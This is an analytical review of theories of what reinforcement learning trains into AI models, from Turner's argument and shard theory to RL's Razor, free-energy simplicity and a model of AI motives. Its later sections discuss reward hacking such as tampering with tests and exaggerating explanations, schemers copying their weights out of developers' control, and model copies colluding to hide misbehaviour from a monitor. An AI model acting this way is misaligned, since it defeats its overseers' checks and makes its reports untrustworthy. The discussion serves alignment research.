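Turner argues that even if training selects for reward, it doesn't follow that the resulting agents will pursue reward, because the same inference fails for evolution. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on directly or through relatives, but it didn't produce people whose main aim is to spread their genes.

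He answers more specifically that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies it. Suppose an agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then favours pursuing reward, the goal and red objects equally. The indeterminacy among policies with equal return therefore extends to motives. This removes one reason to expect reward optimizers, but it gives no reason to expect agents that pursue the goal instead.

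Some convergence theorems guarantee an optimal policy, but Turner concludes that they don't apply to realistic training "even in spirit". Turner's example is value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated values for all states and repeatedly passes value back from each state to those that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world carried a huge reward, its value would eventually spread to the agent's present location, and the agent would set off to find it. People aren't compelled to do this, and many avoid addictive drugs because they foresee the effect. Value iteration also assumes a complete description of the environment. Without one, an algorithm has to keep trying every action in every state to get the same guarantee, and a robot that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself. Turner is right that the theorems give no general guarantee for realistic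 training, but some parts of a task may be small enough for training to explore thoroughly.

In *Models Don’t “Get Reward”*, Ringer (2023) restates the argument in terms of selection and rejects the comparison of a model to a dog that learns to sit because it likes biscuits. The training program computes the reward outside the model, then changes the model's weights. The model takes some actions in one run and starts the next with slightly different weights. Ringer compares this to breeding from the dogs that sit, without ever giving them a biscuit. The analogy is imperfect because gradient descent adjusts one network rather than choosing among many finished ones.

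Ringer's account makes the CoinRun result less puzzling. The reward selected for both "always move right" and "move towards the coin", so an agent that later runs past the coin need not have changed internally. Ringer also distinguishes two ways training on human approval could produce deception. Raters may approve of misleading answers because they don't realise the answers are misleading, and training then makes such answers more common without any goal behind them. Or training may produce a model that pursues an internal goal closely correlated with approval, and that model may deceive people to achieve it. Ringer goes too far when he says that, because the model never sees the reward, its learned goal obviously can't be to get more reward. A network can represent something it never receives as input if it can infer it from other information.

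### Shards

Shard theory, which Pope and Turner developed in 2022, describes how past reinforcement might shape decisions. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Berkeley research centre CHAI, defines shards as influences on decisions that were formed by past reinforcement and become active in particular contexts. When someone sees a friend smile, for example, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet or to tell a joke. After many such events, the person has something like a friendship shard, which affects decisions when friends are around and has little influence elsewhere.

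A policy made of shards could pursue rubbish in kitchens and ignore it in gardens, or weigh several drives against one another, unlike an agent that has one goal and applies it everywhere. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the programme, describes its aim as explaining the systematic relationship between reinforcement schedules and learned values. So far the theory mostly provides vocabulary. It doesn't specify how to count the shards in a network, measure their strength, or predict which will prevail when a situation activates several.

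### Whether training favours thinking about reward

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, objected in a comment on Turner's essay that gradient descent does search for policies that earn a lot of reward. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to earn more than trying to complete the task, so training should favour reward-seeking over time. He doubted that incomplete exploration would prevent this unless the reward matched task completion almost perfectly, which he called "an extremely strong condition".

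In the bandit, training misses B because B is rarely sampled. But an agent that thinks about reward and one that thinks about the task will mostly act alike, so neither way of thinking needs to be rare. If we model the two ways of thinking as the arms of a bandit, with equal starting probabilities and 0.1 more reward per episode for thinking about reward, exact gradient updates with α = 1 raise the probability of thinking about reward to 99 per cent in about 540 steps. If it yields no extra reward, the expected update is zero. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how often thinking about reward would increase reward in training, and on whether the model has such thoughts at all.

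Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, said that an agent might well learn to care about the task if the reward is accurate almost everywhere and fails only in rare situations, such as when the agent seizes control of the reward itself. He thought this was less likely if the reward is slightly wrong all the time. For example, a system that learns from human ratings can nearly always earn a little more reward by working out what the rater will like. Steven Byrnes replied that regularisation, meaning any pressure that training puts on a network besides the reward, could still favour the policy that earns slightly less. Developers seem to train language models with rewards that are slightly wrong all the time, but nobody in the exchange measured how much more reward a model can earn by working out what raters will like.

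Turner also argued that an agent can influence its own training. He imagined an agent that has been rewarded for finding raspberries and now faces a maze containing a blueberry that carries 100 times the reward. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries and so get fewer raspberries, it may stay out of the maze, and training then never updates it towards blueberries. Jacob Cannell answered that an agent able to predict the update could also predict the reward, and would go for the blueberry. His example was EfficientZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model of its environment. But EfficientZero's designers built it to choose plans with high predicted reward, and the dispute is over whether agents without such a planner would also pursue predicted reward.

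### Agents that track reward

In September 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy gradients, such as REINFORCE and PPO. A model-free method adjusts the policy directly from experience. A model-based method predicts the results of actions and uses those predictions to plan, so it can find a highly rewarded action without having tried it. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a planner for maximal reward, would optimise reward. In a revised version of the essay on his website, TurnTrout, he says he doesn't expect the same of a tree search that relies on a neural network to evaluate positions. He suggests that the most important factor is probably how much of the computation comes from search while the program runs.

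DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess, works in this way, and critics of the essay regard it as a clear case of reward optimisation. The deeper the search, the more it corrects the network's errors about who is winning. Go programs of this type also give up territory when they are ahead to make victory safer, because their search counts wins and ignores margins. This shows that they track the reward itself, not just something that usually accompanies it. It doesn't make them reward optimisers in Turner's sense, because winning is both the task and the reward, and the program never has to choose between the two.

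Model-free training does not rule out policies that track reward, but it can also produce policies that do not, as a bandit with swapped payoffs shows. The left arm pays 1 and the right arm pays 0. A simple network with no input learns by REINFORCE to pull the left arm 99.9 per cent of the time. If the payoffs are swapped after training stops, the network keeps pulling left, because its weights encode a tendency to pull left and no information about payoffs. If training resumes, pulling left earns zero and causes no update, so the network learns only from its rare pulls of the right arm. With a step size of 1, it takes about 1,160 episodes on average to prefer the right arm.

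Now suppose the same algorithm trains a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next and receives its past actions and rewards as input. It trains on many sequences in which the payoffs swap at unpredictable times. Always pulling the same arm earns little here, so training favours networks that detect a swap and respond. Suppose the better arm pays out 80 per cent of the time, the other pays out 20 per cent of the time, and there is a 1 per cent chance of a swap before each pull. After a long run of successes, the best policy is to change arms after three failures in a row. A network that has learned this policy can follow it with its weights frozen. This is meta-learning, in which the training algorithm produces a policy that itself learns from reward.

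So a model-free algorithm can produce either a habit or a policy that pursues the reward wherever it is, depending on the network's inputs and how varied its training is. Ringer's premise that the model never observes the reward is false for the second kind of policy. It is also partly false for a language model that runs tests on its code, if those tests resemble the ones that determine its reward.

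Pretraining weakens Turner's argument in another way. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, before an agent had learned anything about reward. In a later retrospective on TurnTrout, he withdraws this argument because language models learn about reward in pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. If a model's reasoning includes thoughts about reward, training can strengthen them like any others. The original essay had allowed that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward in particular, because they are useful in every task, unlike thoughts about mazes or sonnets.

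### What the view can predict

The swapped arm and CoinRun show that training on a reward doesn't guarantee a system that acts to maximise it. Turner's stronger claim, that trained systems won't primarily value reward, is an empirical prediction that doesn't follow from the policy-gradient update. Its accuracy may differ between a robot that starts from random weights and a pretrained language model.

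His claim that reward isn't an objective at all is partly a matter of wording. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote an earlier paper on how learned goals can differ from training objectives, commented that one can call reward an objective while accepting that it affects behaviour only through updates. Both descriptions imply the same mechanism. De Font Reaulx identifies a similar tension in theories of natural agents, in which reward is supposed to be both a simple innate signal for learning and the thing the agent is trying to achieve.

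The view is useful for guiding research because it draws attention to what the starting network already computes, which actions it samples and the order of its training tasks. It is much less useful for forecasting because it can fit opposite results. One could explain Qwen's decline by supposing that training on mathematics strengthened a habit of going straight to the calculation and reduced attention to the user's constraints. If the share of answers that met the constraints had risen, one could as easily have said that training strengthened a habit of careful reading.

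To predict the result beforehand, one needs to know how an update in one situation changes behaviour in another. For a small step, this has a definite answer. If REINFORCE updates the weights after action a in state s, the log-probability of action b in another state s′ changes by approximately

α · G · ∇log π(b | s′) · ∇log π(a | s)

where the last two factors are vectors and their product is an inner product. For a robot with separate logits in each cell, this product is zero whenever s and s′ are different cells, so training in cell 3 has no effect on cell 7. In a neural network it usually isn't zero. Turner refers in a footnote to the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical object built from inner products of this kind, and suggests that networks learn faster along lines similar to what they already know. Someone who has learned to run from wolves, for example, may need only one encounter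 with a bear to become wary of large furry animals in general.

One can use these products to predict the effect of the next update. But they change as the weights change, and which of them matter depends on which actions the policy happens to sample. Predicting the final policy this way would require following the whole training run step by step, unless some simpler rule determines which policy training ends with.

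## The view that the starting model and simplicity decide among equals

Two recent theories each propose a rule for which policy reinforcement learning produces when several have the same expected return. According to one, it ends at the optimal policy closest to the model it started from. According to the other, it favours policies that a large range of weight settings can produce, which are simple in a precise sense. Both theories rest on theorems about idealised learners and have some support from experiments on real networks, but they don't always predict the same policy.

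### The nearest optimal policy

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measure closeness by KL divergence. For a policy π and a starting model π₀ that each choose one output y from a finite set, this is

D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The divergence of a policy π from the starting model π₀ is zero if the two are identical, and large if π often gives outputs that π₀ almost never gives. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for any other. By the theorem, policy gradient then converges, under certain conditions, to the always-correct policy with the smallest divergence from π₀.

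For example, suppose a network classifies handwritten digits, and any even answer counts as correct. For one untidy image, the starting model answers 4 with probability 0.5, 8 with probability 0.1 and 9 with probability 0.4. Every policy that answers only 4 or 8 has an expected return of 1, but these policies diverge from the starting model by different amounts.

| Policy | Probability of 4 | Probability of 8 | Divergence from the start |
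|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always 8 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |
| Even split | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Nearest | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.51 |

Removing the 9 and dividing the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.6, gives the nearest policy. In general, if the network can represent any distribution, the nearest perfect policy is the starting model's distribution over its correct answers.

The proof alternates between two steps.

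1. Take the current policy, discard its wrong outputs and rescale the rest. The result, q, is the perfect policy with the smallest D(q‖π).
2. The network may be unable to produce q exactly. Among the policies it can produce, find the π′ that fits q best, meaning the one with the smallest D(q‖π′). Then return to step 1.

The gradient of expected reward points in the same direction as the gradient for fitting q, which is the connection with reinforcement learning. In the digit example, an unrestricted network reaches the nearest policy in one round.

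The conditions are strict. The task must have a single step and a reward of 0 or 1. The policies must form an exponential family, which roughly means that their log-probabilities are linear in the adjustable parameters. They must also give every output some probability, so they can approach perfect accuracy but never reach it. Each fit in step 2 must be exact, or the errors must have a finite sum. The finite-sum condition is too weak, because one large error in the first round, followed by exact fits, satisfies it. If the first round ended at 0.6 for the 4 and 0.3 for the 8, later rounds would preserve that ratio and converge to 0.67 and 0.33. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not in general form an exponential family, so real training may miss the nearest policy.

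Ordinary policy gradients also differ from the theorem because they take a small step towards q and then recompute it. With a separate logit for each answer, the expected update to a logit is π(a)·(R(a) − J), as in the bandit. In the digit example J is 0.6, so a first update with a step size of 1 raises the logit for 4 by 0.20 but the logit for 8 by only 0.04. The ratio of their probabilities grows from 5 to about 5.9 and keeps growing. With small steps, 4 makes up about 97 per cent of the correct answers by the time accuracy reaches 99 per cent, and its share approaches 100 per cent if training continues. The starting model still determines which of the two answers is more likely, but that answer ends up with nearly all the probability.

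### Natural policy gradient and maximum entropy

The natural policy gradient does have the property that the theorem describes. It preserves the ratio between equally valued answers, so 4 and 8 stay at five to one. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove a result of this kind for tasks with many steps. They treat training as a continuous flow rather than a series of updates, and assume exact values and a separate probability for each action in each state. The flow then converges to the optimal policy that minimises

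Σₛ d(s) · D( π(·|s) ‖ π₀(·|s) )

where d(s) is the share of discounted time that the policy π spends in state s. If the initial policy chooses all actions with equal probability, minimising this sum is the same as maximising the average entropy of the policy's choices. So in this idealised setting, the natural policy gradient provably selects a maximum-entropy optimum, but only if it starts from the uniform policy. From any other start, it selects the optimum nearest to that start.

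Müller and Cayci also show that after training for a time t, the policy is exactly the one that maximises return minus 1/t times the divergence. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as adding a KL penalty to the objective, and this penalty weakens as training continues.

In the grid with the vase, the flow from a uniform start ends at the policy that entropy regularisation gives at temperatures near zero. That policy breaks the vase in about 65 per cent of runs. The two good moves from cell 2 have equal values only at the end, because a robot that still makes mistakes succeeds more often by going through cell 5. If the robot initially preferred "right" to "down" in cell 2 by nine to one, and was otherwise uniform, it would still prefer "right" by about 4.8 to one at the end. The vase would then survive most runs through cell 2, even though the reward is unchanged.

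The evidence is weaker for ordinary training, which proceeds in separate updates. Müller and Cayci describe two earlier results. The first shows that a natural policy gradient method keeps the probability of every optimal action from shrinking faster than 1/k after k updates, but it doesn't identify the final policy. The second establishes convergence to the maximum-entropy optimum, but for a method with an explicit entropy term that fades during training.

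### Evidence from forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues found their theorem while studying forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns something new. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot, to pick up a can. For each task, they compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a fixed set of example answers. The reward depended only on success, and the training objective had no KL penalty. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, and the robot on opening and closing drawers. At similar levels of success on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept far more of their old abilities.

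Training language models to convergence hundreds of times takes too much compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues also built ParityMNIST, a task in which a small network must name any digit with the same parity as the one in the picture. The network first learned both this task and how to recognise items of clothing. It then trained on the digits alone, while the researchers measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. Using about 500 runs per method, including checkpoints from partway through training, they plotted this forgetting against the KL divergence between the starting and trained models on the digit task. A quadratic curve accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and both training methods lay on the same curve. Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58. For the language models,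 the quadratic fit to KL divergence had an R² of 0.71.

These fits use D(π₀‖π), whereas the theorem concerns D(π‖π₀). In ParityMNIST the theorem's version fits nearly as well, with an R² of 0.93.

Shenfeld and colleagues then asked why reinforcement learning stays closer to the starting model. Unlike imitation, it trains the model on its own samples and lowers the probability of wrong answers. On the chemistry task, they compared four methods, one for each combination of these two features. Both methods that used the model's own samples stayed close to the starting model, including the one that did not penalise wrong answers. This makes sense, because a model seldom samples answers to which it assigns very low probability.

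In ParityMNIST, Shenfeld and colleagues could also calculate the nearest perfect policy and train a network to imitate it. That network forgot less than the ones trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that reinforcement learning in practice stops short of the nearest policy or drifts past it. The experiments therefore support a weaker claim than the theorem does, that reinforcement learning stays closer to the starting model than imitating someone else's answers does. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know whether the relationship holds for the largest models, and they didn't test algorithms that learn from stored samples of earlier policies.

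### Amplifying what the model already does

Even the optimal policy nearest to the starting model can behave very differently from it. Suppose the starting model passes a coding problem's tests by solving the problem in 2 per cent of its attempts and by tampering with the tests in 1 per cent. The nearest policy that always passes keeps this two-to-one ratio, so it tampers in a third of its attempts, about 33 times as often as the starting model.

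The same reasoning may explain why Qwen2.5-7B became worse at meeting users' constraints after training on mathematics. On its training problems, the nearest policy would meet the constraints exactly as often as the starting model's correct answers did. If those answers met the constraints less often than its wrong answers, training would make the model meet them less often, even though the reward ignored them. A researcher could check this before training by sampling from the starting model, so the theory allows a prediction here that the history of reinforcement doesn't.

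Experiments with deliberately bad rewards made the influence of the starting model look even larger. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group average. The experiments differed only in the reward. The model's initial accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, was 49.4 per cent.

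| The model received a reward when | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| its answer was correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matched the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| its answer matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a simulated coin toss came up heads | 21.4 |
| its answer was in the required format | 13.8 |

When a coin toss decides the reward, every policy has an expected return of one half, so every policy is optimal. The optimal policy nearest to the starting model is the starting model itself. The nearest-optimum principle therefore predicts no change, but accuracy rose by 21 points.

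Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to code reasoning, their term for writing Python in a solution without being able to run it. The share of answers with code rose from 65 per cent to over 90 per cent. Before training, the model was right in 60.9 per cent of answers with code and 28.0 per cent of those without. If these accuracies had stayed the same, a model that always wrote code would have gained only 11.5 points, so the coin-toss reward must have changed something else as well.

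A random reward strengthens each habit about as often as it weakens it, so something else has to make some habits grow. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change the probability of each word. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent. A word with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, but a word with a probability of 0.9 never does, because a probability can't rise to 1.08. The rule therefore restrains increases for rare words more than for common ones, so habits that were already likely tend to grow.

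*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains mainly to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems in pretraining. On a new benchmark without such problems, only correct rewards consistently improved performance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, cites a test in which models were given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B, a model from another developer. Shao and colleagues' own results also support this explanation. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition held after the models' training data ends, the rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

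Contamination and amplification are compatible, since a memorised answer is also acquired in pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that seem to switch the network from reasoning to recalling stored answers. But the study assumes that questions the model got wrong before training and right afterwards were leaked, which is part of what is in dispute.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that researchers have found contamination only in test sets such as MATH-500, and that the training sets in these experiments aren't among the sources listed for the Qwen models. This answers the suspicion that the model had memorised its training problems, but the main objection remains, because memorised test problems would inflate a test score. The paper also argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. *Checking the Checkers* offers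 the model's general strength as another explanation, since the bias from clipping looks too small to act as a signal and some models outside the Qwen family improve too. The experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models, and the review leaves the question open.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also argue that, to count as improving reasoning, reinforcement learning should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training. A model that does badly only because its prompt is unsuitable can appear to gain a lot from almost any training.

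Despite these disagreements, the starting model clearly affects what a given reward produces. Most of the spurious rewards that helped the Qwen models did nothing for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. *Checking the Checkers* describes a similar difference in reward hacking, where a model exploits an error in its reward. Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking even after researchers primed it to hack, while Qwen models of similar size did not. Shao and colleagues take their results as further support for the hypothesis that reinforcement learning brings out abilities the model already has, but they limit this claim to the amounts of computation that open-source projects use. Longer training may produce behaviour that the starting model would almost never show.

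### Simplicity as a range of weights

The other theory is about how much of the space of possible weights each policy takes up. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends singular learning theory to reinforcement learning. Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour.

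They replace training with an idealised learner that considers all settings of the weights at once. After n runs, it gives a setting w a plausibility proportional to

φ(w) · exp( −n · Gₙ(w) )

where φ is the plausibility before any data and Gₙ is the regret estimated from the runs. A region of similar settings gains plausibility if its regret is low, and also if it is large. Minus the logarithm of its total plausibility, before rescaling all the totals to sum to one, is the region's free energy:

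F ≈ n · G + λ · log n

The learner concentrates on the region with the lowest free energy. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how precisely the weights must be set.

The logarithm comes from how the plausible part of a region shrinks. After n runs, settings whose regret exceeds the region's minimum by much more than 1/n have lost most of their plausibility. Suppose the excess regret is w² for a single weight w. It stays below 1/n while w is between −1/√n and 1/√n, so the width of the plausible range is proportional to n^(−1/2), and λ is 1/2. Another weight that needs the same precision adds another 1/2, while a weight that has no effect adds nothing. A policy with a low λ is simple in the sense that few weights need precise values. λ depends on the network's design, so a description of the policy in words doesn't determine it. Informal arguments about which motives are simplest use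 a looser notion of simplicity.

Now compare a simple policy that has a regret of 0.02 and a λ of 5 with a perfect policy that has a λ of 20. Their free energies are equal when

0.02 · n + 5 · log n = 20 · log n

which gives n/log n = 15/0.02 = 750, or an n of about 6,600. After 1,000 runs, the free energies are about 55 for the simple policy and 138 for the perfect one, so the learner strongly prefers the policy that earns less. After 10,000 runs, they are about 246 and 184, and the preference has reversed. The switch is sudden because plausibility depends exponentially on free energy. Ignoring the smaller terms that the formula leaves out, about 260 runs beyond the crossover are enough to change the odds from even to 100 to one.

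At least for the idealised learner, the formula gives a definite rule for choosing between policies with equal regret. The policy with the lower λ is favoured at every n for which the formula is accurate, and if the two values of λ differ by one, the odds in its favour are roughly n to one.

The proof requires that no run can earn more than the best expected return from its starting state. Deterministic environments satisfy this if the network can represent an optimal policy. A bandit whose better arm gives a reward of 1 on 80 per cent of pulls and 0 on the rest does not, because a single pull can earn 1 while the best expected return is 0.8. For policies that are only locally optimal, the theorem needs another condition, which has to be checked case by case. Elliott and colleagues also leave open how this learner relates to gradient descent, which adjusts one setting of the weights and never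 compares all possible settings.

### A mouse, a cheese and opposing staircases

They therefore use the theory to make predictions, which they test in a small simulated world. A mouse moves through an 11-by-11 grid to find a cheese and earns a reward for reaching it, discounted for each step it takes. In the main experiment, the cheese is in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and in a random position in the rest. The policy is a neural network with 15 convolutional layers, trained with REINFORCE. The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so the researchers can calculate regret exactly at any point in training.

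In a typical run, the policy passes through three phases. At first, the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is. Next, it heads for the top-left corner and passes through the cheese if the cheese is on the way. Finally, it goes straight to the cheese. Each phase lasts for some time, and the policy changes fairly abruptly from one to the next.

At each change, regret falls sharply and the estimate of λ rises sharply, and both stay roughly flat between changes. Over 25 training runs, the estimates for the three phases averaged about 28, 126 and 329. Those for the second and third phases varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 47 and 85.

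This agrees with the theory's prediction that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. It is weaker evidence that simplicity causes this order. Finding the cheese wherever it is takes more computation than drifting towards a corner, so most theories of learning would predict that the better policy comes later and is more complex.

The phases show that the network, after experience with the cheese in the corner, heads for the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. Müller and Cayci's proof does not cover this, because its learner has separate probabilities for every state, so the same experience could not have this effect.

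Elliott and colleagues also draw a conclusion about safety. If training had ended in the second phase, the mouse would have seemed to want to reach the corner, although the optimal policy under its reward was to find the cheese. The agent in CoinRun that runs to the end of the level behaves similarly. Under the theory, even an ideal Bayesian learner could prefer such a policy given that much data, so poor optimisation need not be the cause.

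Most of the experiment compares policies with different regret. The final phase bears most directly on ties, because the estimate of λ slowly falls while the policy and its regret hardly change. This suggests that training keeps moving towards simpler ways of computing the same behaviour, but it doesn't show that training would choose the simplest of several equally good behaviours.

### Where the two theories could disagree

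According to *RL's Razor*, the starting model always decides which of the policies with equal expected return training produces, however long training lasts. In the free-energy formula, the starting model can have an effect only through φ, which contributes a constant, while the effect of λ grows with log n. Elliott and colleagues accept that the constant can matter when n is small.

The starting model matters for longer when the difference in λ is smaller. Suppose it favours the more complex of two perfect policies by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. If their coefficients differ by 10, the simpler policy overtakes the other once n¹⁰ exceeds e⁵⁰, after about 150 runs, though the formula may not be accurate for so small an n. If the coefficients differ by 2, this takes about 72 billion runs, so in practice the more complex policy would stay ahead. Nobody has measured both the starting advantage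 and the difference in λ for two competing policies in a large language model.

The comparison also treats pretraining as a prior. But gradient descent starts from one particular setting of the weights and moves in small steps, so it may never reach a simpler policy that is far away. This gives the starting model more influence than it has in the formula. The results with random rewards are a problem for both theories, because they depend on expected return and don't include clipping.

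ParityMNIST could help distinguish these possibilities. In pretraining, the network learned to spread its answers over all the digits of the right parity. If closeness to the starting model decides, the network should still spread its answers in roughly the original proportions after long further training. If ordinary gradient steps drift as they do in the example with 4 and 8, the digit that was initially most likely for each image should become dominant. If simplicity decides, the network might give the same even digit for every even image, since that plausibly requires less precision in the weights.

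## The view that several kinds of motive fit the same reward

A coding model that earns full marks throughout training might be seeking reward, seeking deployment, or following a separate habit for each kind of task. These motives could all produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour once circumstances change. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and colleagues (2025) propose a way to predict which motives training would strengthen. Like Turner, they think of reward as strengthening some computations over others. Unlike him, they expect training to favour several motives, including reward-seeking. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Mallen works, extended the model in 2026.

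### Selection and priors

A cognitive pattern, in this model, is any computation inside the network that affects its actions, such as a circuit that makes a robot reach for rubbish when it sees some. Its influence is how much it changes what the network does. One could measure this by disabling the pattern and calculating the KL divergence between the action probabilities without it and with it. If a network tampers with a test 30 per cent of the time, but 5 per cent after researchers disable a circuit, the divergence is about 0.20. Mallen and colleagues offer the measure only as an illustration, because what researchers disable need not correspond to anything meaningful.

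A motive is a pattern that favours whichever actions the model expects to lead to some result X. X can be as large as long-term power or as small as a closing bracket after every opening one. This definition fits any behaviour at all, since one can always describe a model as wanting, in each situation, exactly the action it takes. Describing a model's motives therefore predicts nothing by itself. The predictions come from two further claims:

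1. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads the selection process to strengthen it.
2. Implicit priors also affect which patterns end up with influence. These include pretraining, inductive biases and anything else that matters apart from selection on behaviour.

### The causal graph for a coding agent

The main example is an agent whose developers reward it for each test its code passes, and add a score from a reward model, a second network trained to rate answers. A simplified version of the causal graph is a chain:

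actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power → paperclips

"Influence in deployment" means that the pattern still affects what the agent does once developers put the agent to use. Making paperclips is the field's standard example of an arbitrary long-term goal.

One can estimate how strongly training favours a motive by finding its goal on the graph and asking whether a competent agent with that goal would also gain influence in deployment. An agent that wants to pass tests would, because passing tests leads to reward and so to influence. An agent that wants paperclips would too, because it needs that influence to make them.

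Some goals lie off the causal chain that runs from an agent's actions, through reward, to reinforcement. Suppose an agent wants a high reward number in the log files. If it passes more tests, both the logged number and the real reward go up. If it edits the log, only the logged number goes up, so training doesn't strengthen the motive. How much training reinforces this motive therefore depends on whether the agent can edit the log.

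### Three families that can earn the maximum

Suppose a task has ten tests worth one point each, and one of them is faulty and accepts only a wrong answer. The reward model adds one point for a good explanation and another if the explanation exaggerates how well the code works. An agent that wants to do what its developers intended writes correct code and describes it honestly, so it earns 9 + 1 = 10 points. The maximum is 12, and Mallen and colleagues describe three families of motive that can lead an agent to earn it.

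Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that directly causes selection. The best-known kind is the reward-seeker, which chooses actions because it expects them to be rewarded. It adds a special case to its code for the faulty test and exaggerates in its explanation. An influence-seeker wants influence in deployment for its own sake and does the same things, because in this simple graph only reward leads to influence.

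Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also distinguishes agents that want reward for a whole episode from agents that want a high return on just the current action. The two behave alike if one reward arrives at the end of the episode, as is usual for language models, but training algorithms can make them behave differently. With clipping, the action with the highest expected return may not even be the one that training selects for most strongly. Suppose a safe action always returns 1, while a gamble returns 20 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The gamble has twice the expected return, but if clipping limits the effect of any single run to that of a return of 1, it gains on average only a tenth as much influence as the safe action. An agent that maximises return would therefore take the gamble, while an influence-seeker would take the safe action.

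Schemers want an outcome that they could help bring about by having influence in deployment. An agent that wants paperclips in the long run might earn all 12 points so that it can pursue them after training. Schemers may score slightly below the maximum because they sometimes have reason to risk their selection, for example by copying their weights out of the developers' control. If they can't reliably tell a trap from a real opportunity, training may remove them. Their goals can also vary with context. Mallen and colleagues cite Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that schemed to protect animal welfare in some contexts and harmlessness in others.

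The third family consists of mixtures of narrow motives. One motive might be to pass every visible test, including the faulty one, and another to sound confident when a reward model is likely to be scoring. Neither involves wanting reward, yet together they earn 12 points. A model with such a mixture does badly on an unfamiliar training task that none of its narrow motives suits. If the model also has a general motive that leads to the right action there, training strengthens that motive rather than the narrow ones. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward function, so one narrow motive for each could be enough.

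### Why the intended motive scores lower

The intended motive loses two points in the example because the reward is flawed, but much rarer flaws can also matter. Suppose only one task in a hundred has a faulty test and the reward model is fair, so the average gap is 0.01 points per task. If we again treat motives as the arms of a bandit, the natural policy gradient with a step size of 1 would take about 460 updates to move the odds from even to 100 to one in favour of the exploiting motive. This assumes the model has tried exploiting faulty tests. Mallen and colleagues think many current models finish training without ever having tried some of the hacks that would have raised their reward.

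Developers can close the gap by repairing the reward. They can also change the instructions, a method known as inoculation prompting. If they tell the model to make every test pass by any means, special-casing the faulty test becomes a way of following instructions, and a model motivated to follow instructions earns the full reward.

A model can also keep the intended motive while picking up a few unintended habits that earn the reward this motive would miss. Or training may change the model's beliefs rather than its motives. A model that loses reward for refusing to hard-code a wrong answer might come to believe that its developers want hard-coded answers. It would stop hard-coding them if the developers convinced it otherwise, but a model that wanted to pass tests for its own sake would not.

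### Offering a reward for bad behaviour

Training alone can't distinguish between motives that earn the same reward, but an experiment called an honest test can distinguish some of them. Developers sincerely offer the model a high reward for doing something plainly harmful or useless. In one version, they give it full control of its own training in an isolated environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum.

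| What the model wants | Expected response if it believes the offer |
|---|---|
| Reward in the current episode | Accepts, even if developers later train the behaviour away |
| Influence in deployment | Refuses, because accepting would put its deployment at risk |
| A long-term goal that requires deployment | Usually refuses, for the same reason |
| A mixture of narrow results | Depends on which motives the situation activates |
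| What its developers intended | Refuses, because the behaviour is bad |

If a model accepts the offer, that is good evidence that something is wrong. A refusal is much harder to interpret, because an influence-seeker, a schemer and a well-intentioned model would all refuse. A reward-seeker that didn't believe the offer would also refuse, and Redwood Research expects models to distrust such offers by default.

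The motives can also lead to different behaviour when a model has to monitor another copy of itself. A reward-seeker has little reason to conceal the copy's misbehaviour, because its own reward depends on reporting accurately. An influence-seeker might keep quiet if it expects a report to end both copies' deployment. A schemer has the strongest reason to collude, because the copy shares its long-term goal.

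### Testing as a second round of selection

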